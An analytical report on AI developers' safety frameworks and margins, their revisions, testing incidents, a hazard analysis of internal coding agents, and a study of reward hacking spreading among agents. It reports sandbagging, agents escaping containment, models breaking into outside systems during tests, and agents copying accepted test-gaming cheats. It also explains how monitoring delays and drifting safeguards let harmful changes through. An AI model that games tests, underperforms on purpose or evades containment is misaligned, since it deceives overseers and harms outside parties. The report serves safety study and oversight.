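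A model can cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, so developers try to design tests that raise an alarm early. The first frameworks measured the gap between alarm and threshold in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training methods. A developer that triples both its computing power and its training efficiency increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for a 6× buffer, meaning that a test should raise the alarm when a model has a sixth of the effective compute at which it would cross the threshold (Anthropic, 2026).

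Whether 6× is enough depends on how often the developer tests. If a model only just avoids setting off the alarm, then by the next test its distance from the threshold will be:

remaining factor = buffer / growth in effective compute between tests

With a 6× buffer and a test at every 4× of growth, the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next test. If the developer tests only at every 6×, the model may already have reached the threshold by then. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every 6× and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). It promised "an adequate safety buffer" but didn't give a size, which by this formula had to be larger than 6×.

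Fine-tuning also uses up the buffer. Suppose three months of fine-tuning improve a model as much as a 1.3× increase in effective compute. Combined with 4× growth in effective compute, the total is 5.2×, which is within a 6× buffer. At the same rate, six months of fine-tuning would be equivalent to a 1.69× increase, bringing the total to about 6.8×, which exceeds the buffer.

Tests can also be wrong, usually because testers fail to get a model's best performance out of it. In a hypothetical example, a developer sets a threshold at 80 points on a test of planning cyberattacks. Its model scores 65, with a standard deviation of 4 across repeated tests, so the developer estimates about a one in 11,000 chance that the model is really over the threshold. But a more persistent team could get 10 more points out of the same model, which would reduce the margin to 5 points, or 1.25 standard deviations,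 and raise the chance to about 11%. Repeating the original test would not correct the error, because it is in the same direction each time.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which developers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires testers who find this to either overcome it or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. This bound allows for error, although it is itself an estimate.

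### The margin clause in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

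Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to apply their criteria for acceptable risk "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the areas below. Systemic risk roughly means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The last column compares each area with the chemical plant's cooling system.

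| Area of uncertainty | Example in the Code | Counterpart at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| "systemic risk sources" | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" | The reaction gives off more heat |
| "systemic risk assessments" | "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments" | The thermometer reads too low |
| "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations" | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | The cooling removes less heat |

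The clause covers load, capacity and measurement error, as an engineer would expect, but it doesn't give a number. A nuclear operator must keep the calculated temperature of its fuel cladding below 2,200 °F, whereas an AI developer must choose a margin and argue that it is appropriate. The most useful phrase in the clause may be "historical accuracy". If a company's tests have underestimated its last five models by an average of 10 points, it has good reason to add at least 10 points to the next result.

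Companies must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. If the risk is likely to become unacceptable soon, they must act before it does, for example by restricting access to the model. The AI Office can use the reports to compare companies' margins only if the companies describe them in comparable terms.

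### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four, covering weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas | "Critical" levels in four areas, with lower "tracked" levels in some |
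| Buffer | No fixed size; risk reports every three to six months | No fixed size; High comes before Critical | An "alert threshold" short of each Critical level, size not stated |
| Unit | Mostly verbal descriptions; rate of AI progress for automated research | Mostly verbal descriptions; speed of AI research for self-improvement | Test results and expert judgement |
| Who can change it | The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company | A group of company leaders approves the thresholds; top management decides on safeguards under a board committee's oversight | Google DeepMind, which can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it |

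None of the three gives its buffer a number, and none needs an outsider's consent to change it.

The thresholds for automated AI research are the closest to being measurable. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI probably accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9× a year, it would have to grow 81×. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled a company's pace of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's speed criterion but not OpenAI's. Both speed criteria are largely lagging indicators, because much of the acceleration would have happened before anyone could confirm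 it.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the nearest thing to an explicit buffer. When a model reaches it, staff assess how close the model is to the Critical level and plan a response. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold was too sensitive, but Cook and Rasmussen's accepted limit also moves outward in this way, through repeated crossings that cause no harm. A published list of every change to the threshold, with the evidence for it, would help readers distinguish justified corrections from drift.

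Rivals' conduct can affect decisions under all three frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone in danger. Suppose six developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe in a year. If any one of them stopped, the total would fall only from about 5.9% to 4.9%. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and trust to approve the risk report when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the safety officer.

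### Coding the revisions

Barkett and colleagues suggest using the revision history of these documents to tell whether developers are learning or drifting. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and refine or strengthen the thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive and make more allowance for rivals. The table applies this test to six revisions.

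| Revision | Main change | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Drops the 6× buffer and doubles the time allowed between full assessments | Nobody could measure the buffer reliably, and frequent tests were rushed | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allows itself to adjust requirements in response to rivals | A rival may release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Competitive |
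| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard | Insiders contribute little to the risks in question | Ambiguous |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stops promising to meet its full safety standard alone, but adds public risk reports | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in front | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adds tracked levels below some Critical levels | Significant risks can appear earlier | Fits learning |
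| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research | The old definition left a case unclear | Ambiguous |

The October 2024 change followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the 6× buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It had also learned that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". This meant that Anthropic could not measure a 6× buffer, but it gave no reason to think a smaller one was safe. Anthropic changed its rule to match its practice, much as NASA did with its standards for cracked turbine blades, although Anthropic published its lapses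 together with the new rule.

OpenAI's April 2025 change to its safety framework is the clearest case of competitive pressure on a safety margin. At the time, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* singled out a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, among them that it would announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions restrict how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but they also make the limit it accepts depend on the behaviour of the least careful company.

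The same revision reduced four risk levels to two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that the lower two triggered nothing but regrets their removal, because they had helped people compare how dangerous different models were. A year later, Google DeepMind added tracked levels, which call for assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company also raised its security standard for misuse at the same time. These stricter rules are consistent with learning, but they could also have a competitive motive, such as reassuring customers.

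How a coder classifies the May 2025 revision depends on what they look at. Anthropic made a safety argument for the change, saying that the dangers its security standard addressed would come mainly from many users getting around a model's restrictions, and hardly at all from theft by a few employees. But the change took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

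In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others do not. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals all have strong safeguards for highly capable models and its own fall behind.

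Anthropic changed its policy for a competitive reason, but it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses and less careful ones set the pace, had not yet arisen. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to make a documented case about the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic may therefore have rewritten the policy because it honestly doubted the old threshold, because an inconvenient obligation was approaching, or both. In its favour, the new policy requires outside review of some risk reports.

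The July 2026 revision covers a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress weaken, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. The argument is coherent, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the decision also allows a model to do more before it crosses the threshold.

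Three of the six results were ambiguous, so the test separates learning from normalization poorly. One reason is that the release of a powerful model is both a competitive event and a source of safety information, so revisions that follow competitive events usually follow new safety information too. Anyone classifying the revisions also has to rely on the companies' own stated reasons. Researchers could improve the test by having one group rate whether each change was stricter or looser, without seeing its date or author, while another group compiled the timeline of events. The EU Code makes this easier by requiring signatories to record when, how and why they changed a framework.

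### When models under test reached outside systems

According to Barkett and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that escaped containment in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

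These incidents are unusually direct evidence of where a boundary lay, and they show two different weaknesses. OpenAI had a barrier, but its agents were able to defeat it. At Anthropic, the barrier people were counting on was missing. A test of the models' capabilities could have warned OpenAI, but Anthropic needed someone to check that the barrier was in place.

Both failures happened during testing, when the frameworks require fewer safeguards than they do for release. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model externally. OpenAI requires protection against misaligned models with High cyber capability before "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test counts as one. Yet OpenAI had documented the danger before the accident, as Boeing had with its simulator result. In 2025 it warned that a capable enough model might get around the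 barriers and monitoring meant to contain it, which could leave the company unable to track its other risks.

Some practices have changed since then. OpenAI said in October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Both companies also let in outside assessors that autumn, though the timing alone does not show that they did so because of the incidents.

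The frameworks in the comparison all predate the disclosures, so their next revisions will be a cleaner test than the six above. Adding a threshold or safeguard for the testing stage would suggest that the companies are learning, while describing escapes that do little damage as an expected part of testing would suggest that deviance is becoming normal. Under the EU Code, serious incidents and near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework, even when they involve a similar model at another company. OpenAI's July incident may therefore have given Google DeepMind a reason to re-examine its own tests.

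### Do thresholds create false confidence?

Critics argue that frameworks make developers look more in control than they are. A nuclear engineer sets a safety margin using a tested model of the reactor and a limit measured in degrees. An AI developer that names a threshold, designs a test and promises a buffer seems to be doing the same, but its threshold is a written description of a capability, and its test may understate that capability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and by February 2026 Anthropic was finding its own assessments more subjective than it would have liked.

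The commitments can also be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework "isn’t much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the level of assurance that safeguards must provide. Barkett and colleagues cite Coggins and colleagues (2025), who concluded that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any particular practice for reducing risk. Barkett and colleagues worry less about vagueness than about companies drifting even when they comply fully.

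These are good reasons not to treat a framework as proof of safety, but they do not show that a developer would be safer without one. It would still have to decide whether to release each model, but it would not have told anyone what would change its mind. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI had already published a definition of "Critical" and the required response, which is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders could therefore ask at once whether OpenAI had met this requirement.

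Thresholds also make drift easier to see. A historian of the shuttle programme has to reconstruct from memos how NASA came to tolerate eroded O-rings, but anyone can read that Anthropic once had a 6× buffer and then dropped it. This advantage shrinks as general requirements replace thresholds. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models. It admits that developers may disagree about what makes a good assessment. An argument can cover things that a fixed test would miss, but a failed argument is much harder to identify afterwards than a failed test.

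Developers could restore a measurable buffer by tracking the accuracy of their own forecasts. Before testing each new model, a company would publish the score it expected on each dangerous capability, and afterwards the actual score. If models exceeded the forecast by more than 10 points in only one of 20 cases, a 10-point buffer would have been large enough in 95% of cases so far. The company could base the size of its buffer on this record, and outsiders could notice if it shrank the buffer even though its forecast errors had not fallen. The record would not reveal abilities that every test had missed.

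## System-safety analysis of AI agents inside a developer

A record of forecast test scores would help a developer judge what its models can do, but whether people could stop a model in time also depends on the staff, software and rules around it. Capability thresholds do not measure these factors. Engineers in aviation and other industries examine them with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could become dangerous. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three such methods to a frontier AI developer whose own staff use AI agents to write code. It appeared in June, a month before OpenAI's agents escaped containment.

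A coding agent is a model that works on a programming task by itself, sometimes for hours, editing files and running commands. Carlucci and colleagues say an AI developer has lost control when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes agents make in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against estimating probabilities because no catastrophic loss of control has yet occurred to base the estimates on. They also rejected fault trees and similar methods, which trace an accident to a part that failed.

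| Method | What analysts start from | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | A model of who controls what | Commands that are dangerous if missing, wrong or badly timed |
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | A written plan for running a system | Missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | A description of everyday work | Ordinary variations that could combine |

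Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a composite developer, based on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of the companies' risk reports and technical documents, a California law on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act. They assumed it already had access controls, monitoring, human review of code, incident reporting and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running agents.

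In this model, an employee gives an agent a task and submits the resulting code. Automated tests and a human reviewer determine whether the code enters the company's codebase. A monitoring team, which also uses AI, examines records of the agents' work.

### STPA and the stop command

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) applies Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control. In one of its examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the device worked as designed and disabled them because of the ship's motion, which stopped the ferry service until enough tow trucks arrived.

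Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, the kind of diagram Leveson's group made of NASA, and examine each command in it. A command can be dangerous in four ways. With an aircraft's automatic brakes, for example, it is dangerous if the system:

- does not brake on landing;
- brakes during a normal takeoff;
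- starts braking too late after touchdown;
- stops braking while the aircraft is still moving too fast.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen.

At the AI developer, one such command is an order from safety staff to stop an agent. If an agent is doing harm, failing to give the order or giving it too late is dangerous. An unnecessary order can also do damage, since colleagues may take the next one less seriously.

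A stop command can come too late even if nobody makes a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring systems that reviewed an agent's work after a session ended, and OpenAI had reported a delay of about 30 minutes. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, and a person reviews the session half an hour after it ends. Nobody sees the change for seven and a half hours, even though the monitor, the reviewer and the stop command all work.

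Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 scenarios of this kind and grouped them into 35 types. In one type, an approval procedure takes too long. In another, normalization of deviance, staff have seen so many harmless alerts that they stop responding to real ones.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison researchers had made, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. But they are promoting their own method, and a longer list of causes is not evidence of fewer accidents. STPA also considers the worst case. Analysts can rank the results by how bad the loss would be, but the method doesn't indicate how likely each scenario is. A developer with 250 scenarios would still have to decide which to address first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because they lacked the companies' internal data.

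### STECA and responsibilities without an owner

STPA works best on a fairly detailed design. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) introduced STECA for an earlier stage, when engineers have only a concept of operations, a plain-language account of how a system will run. Safety reviews at this stage often give designers little they can use. For example, one review of a new air traffic system listed "Human error" as a possible cause of hazards.

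STECA analysts read the text to identify who controls each process, what they can do to it, and how they learn the result. Suppose a plan for the hypothetical chemical plant contains the sentence "the reactor will be shut down if it overheats". This leaves out who shuts the reactor down and how that person learns its temperature.

AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' documents and the laws in force. They then followed the procedure from Fleming's *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015). In a model with 21 control relationships, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

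The public documents covered everyday safeguards in some detail. Most of the gaps there concerned capacity, such as whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of new code. Governance had more basic gaps. Carlucci and colleagues could not find a named person or team responsible for:

- maintaining the policy on which internal systems a model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires;
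- pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

They also found no one responsible for the rules governing four safeguards: access controls, limits on agents' commands, automated security tests and sandboxes. A sandbox can enforce its settings perfectly even as those settings become too permissive.

The most striking gap was that nobody had specific authority to pause or restrict a model already in use, although the analysts' table gives a senior safety executive a general power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The same executive could explicitly let staff use a new model temporarily before a full audit. An employee who wants to start using a model early therefore knows whom to ask, but one who wants to withdraw it may have to find out during an emergency. Commercial pressure already favours wider use, so an unclear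 procedure for cutting back makes drift more likely.

The companies may have filled these gaps internally without saying so publicly. The composite may also hide other gaps. If Anthropic names an owner for some task and OpenAI does not, the task has an owner in the combined document and the analysts find nothing missing. A regulator would learn more by repeating the analysis for each company separately.

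### FRAM and ordinary variation

Hollnagel's *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018) applies the Safety-II idea that the same everyday adjustments lead to both successes and accidents. Analysts using the method (FRAM) divide an activity into functions and describe each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. In Hollnagel's example of making instant noodles, pouring boiling water produces covered noodles, which are the input to waiting, and the instructions on the lid set how long to wait. Two functions are linked when the output of one is an aspect of the other. Analysts then consider how each output might vary, for example by being late or imprecise, and whether the variations could cancel out or reinforce one another. Functional resonance is Hollnagel's term for a noticeable effect that arises when several small variations coincide.

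At the AI developer, many of these variations coincide when a reviewer decides whether to accept new code. On a busy afternoon, an employee may skim the agent's work before submitting it. The agent's explanation may be plausible but slightly wrong, and the monitor's risk score may arrive after the decision. Each of these is ordinary, but together they could lead a competent reviewer to accept a harmful change.

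Carlucci and colleagues found two ways an agent's output can weaken the review. Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, so they tend to check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. And as agents write more of the codebase, including its tests and documentation, any systematic bias they have becomes part of the standard for judging later work. NASA's baseline for O-ring damage shifted in a similar way, although people made the judgments in that case.

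### How several safeguards loosen together

Carlucci and colleagues call another pattern correlated control drift. The safety team, managers and security staff set the rules for every other function, including what an agent may do, how much review its code needs, and when the monitor raises an alert. Over several months, they make a series of reasonable adjustments:

1. They grant agents exceptions to their usual permissions because the exceptions save time.
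2. They remove alerts that have never detected a real problem.
3. They keep the requirement for human review unchanged while the volume of code grows.
4. They install a better model without updating its standing instructions.

All four adjustments result from the same pressures: the wish to get more done, fatigue with false alarms, and growing trust in the agents. Each one therefore reduces control.

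The third can happen without anyone relaxing a rule. Suppose reviewers have 400 hours a week and receive 800 changes, so each change gets half an hour. If agents raise the number of changes to 2,400, each gets ten minutes. An auditor would still find that a person had reviewed every change, as the policy requires.

The combined effect can be much larger than any team expects. In a hypothetical example, a harmful change must get past four independent safeguards, each of which misses 10% of such changes.

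| What the company does | Harmful changes that get through, per 10,000 attempted |
|---|---|
| Keeps all four safeguards as they were | 1 |
| Loosens one, so that it misses 20% | 2 |
| Loosens all four in the same way | 16 |

Each team could correctly calculate that its own adjustment would only double the number of harmful changes getting through if the other teams changed nothing. If all the teams make their adjustments and agents also write three times as much code, with the same share of harmful changes, 48 harmful changes get through instead of 1. Real safeguards are probably less independent than this example assumes, even before any adjustments, because an AI monitor may share some blind spots with the agent it watches.

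Rasmussen predicted that layered defences would degenerate under cost pressure. The FRAM analysis adds that this can happen through the single set of policies that governs all the layers. It also shows that the drift is easy to miss, because an analysis of a single coding task treats policies as fixed background conditions. Analysts see the drift only if they treat the policies as changing over months. Code reviewers have the same difficulty because they judge one change at a time. Someone who owned all the rules could examine their combined effect, but the STECA analysis found no named owner for this role.

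### When a new model arrives

Replacing a model can immediately open a similar gap. The monitoring team has adjusted its alerts to the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones. If both models attempt the same number of harmful changes, but the monitor missed 10% of the old model's and misses 40% of the new model's, four times as many get past it.

A developer knows when it will replace a model, so it can test its monitors and review procedures against the new model before giving staff access, or limit what the model may do until the safeguards are updated. Correlated drift doesn't happen on a known date, so the developer has to compare its current settings with the original ones on a regular schedule.

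The two can also combine. Staff may have granted an exception after watching a weaker model use it safely for a year. If the stronger model inherits the exception, its permission rests on evidence about a different model. A developer could prevent this by cancelling all exceptions whenever it changes models and requiring staff to justify each one again.

### What the analysis leaves out

Hollnagel designed FRAM to describe work-as-done, which analysts learn about by watching and interviewing people. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which mostly describe work-as-imagined. Their patterns are therefore hypotheses about how safeguards could weaken and do not show that any company's safeguards have drifted.

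FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. If a model deliberately behaved better when it expected to be watched, its good record would be misleading, and the developer would need a method designed for adversaries. None of the patterns depends on such behaviour, so they would matter even if every model were well intentioned.

FRAM analysts normally treat technology as stable and people as variable. This assumption also proved unsuitable, because an AI agent's output can vary as widely as a person's, and the agent works much faster. Carlucci and colleagues had to override the default, and they suggest that the method needs a new category.

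The results also depend on judgement. Other analysts might draw different boundaries and find different hazards. Language models suggested some of the scenarios and patterns, which may have skewed the selection. The analysts did drop one pattern because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic, and another because it was only a matter of ordinary software quality management.

### Metrics for detecting drift

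A safety framework can show that a safeguard exists, but not whether it still works as well as it did six months ago. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose operational figures regularly as leading indicators. The table lists their examples and how each could mislead.

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' work that is monitored | Agents working unobserved | Coverage stays high while staff relax the alert thresholds |
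| Time from an alert to an intervention | Staff falling behind | The time falls because staff have removed the difficult alerts |
| Volume of agents' code relative to reviewers' capacity | Less attention to each change | Managers overestimate how much a reviewer can handle |
| Quality of review in a sample of cases | Reviewers missing more problems | The people checking the sample have the same blind spots |
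| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox limits | Temporary exceptions becoming permanent | The number falls because managers make the exceptions standard policy |

The last row shows the accepted limit moving outward. If the company made all its exceptions permanent, the count of exceptions would fall, and an outsider who tracked only that count would see an improvement. The count is therefore useful only alongside a record of changes to the policy.

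Publishing all of this could help attackers. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures and give the complete data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an outside contractor. Current laws generally do not require such data. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could ask for it, though the companies would decide whether to provide it.

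### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

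| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with the shared record still empty | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The high rate of cheating with an empty record came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when Vaid gave them that sentence, while only 4 of 68 cheated after Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

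A low rate of cheating by single agents can therefore be a poor predictor of cheating in a team. If each of 16 agents independently cheats 7% of the time, at least one will cheat in the first round about 69% of the time. If the system accepts a cheating agent's code, the other 15 agents can see it.

Correcting the record afterwards only partly helped. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Agents seem to have learned how to cheat from the record, not just that cheating was allowed, since many copied cheats that the system had rejected.

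Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others.

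The results resemble normalization of deviance in that agents broke a written rule far more often once the system had accepted a violation. They are weaker evidence of drift, which is gradual and lasting, because one accepted cheat was enough to change most agents' behaviour and the change mostly did not last. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

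The size of the effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

In a real company, accepted code stays in the codebase, where later agents read it, so the effect could last longer than it did in the experiments, which gave agents an empty record for each new problem. To test for drift, researchers could start a shared record with a very minor breach of the rules, keep that record through a hundred tasks, and measure whether later breaches become more serious. If agents only repeated the original breach, they would be imitating it, but if each accepted breach led to a slightly more serious one, their accepted limit would be moving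 as Cook and Rasmussen described.
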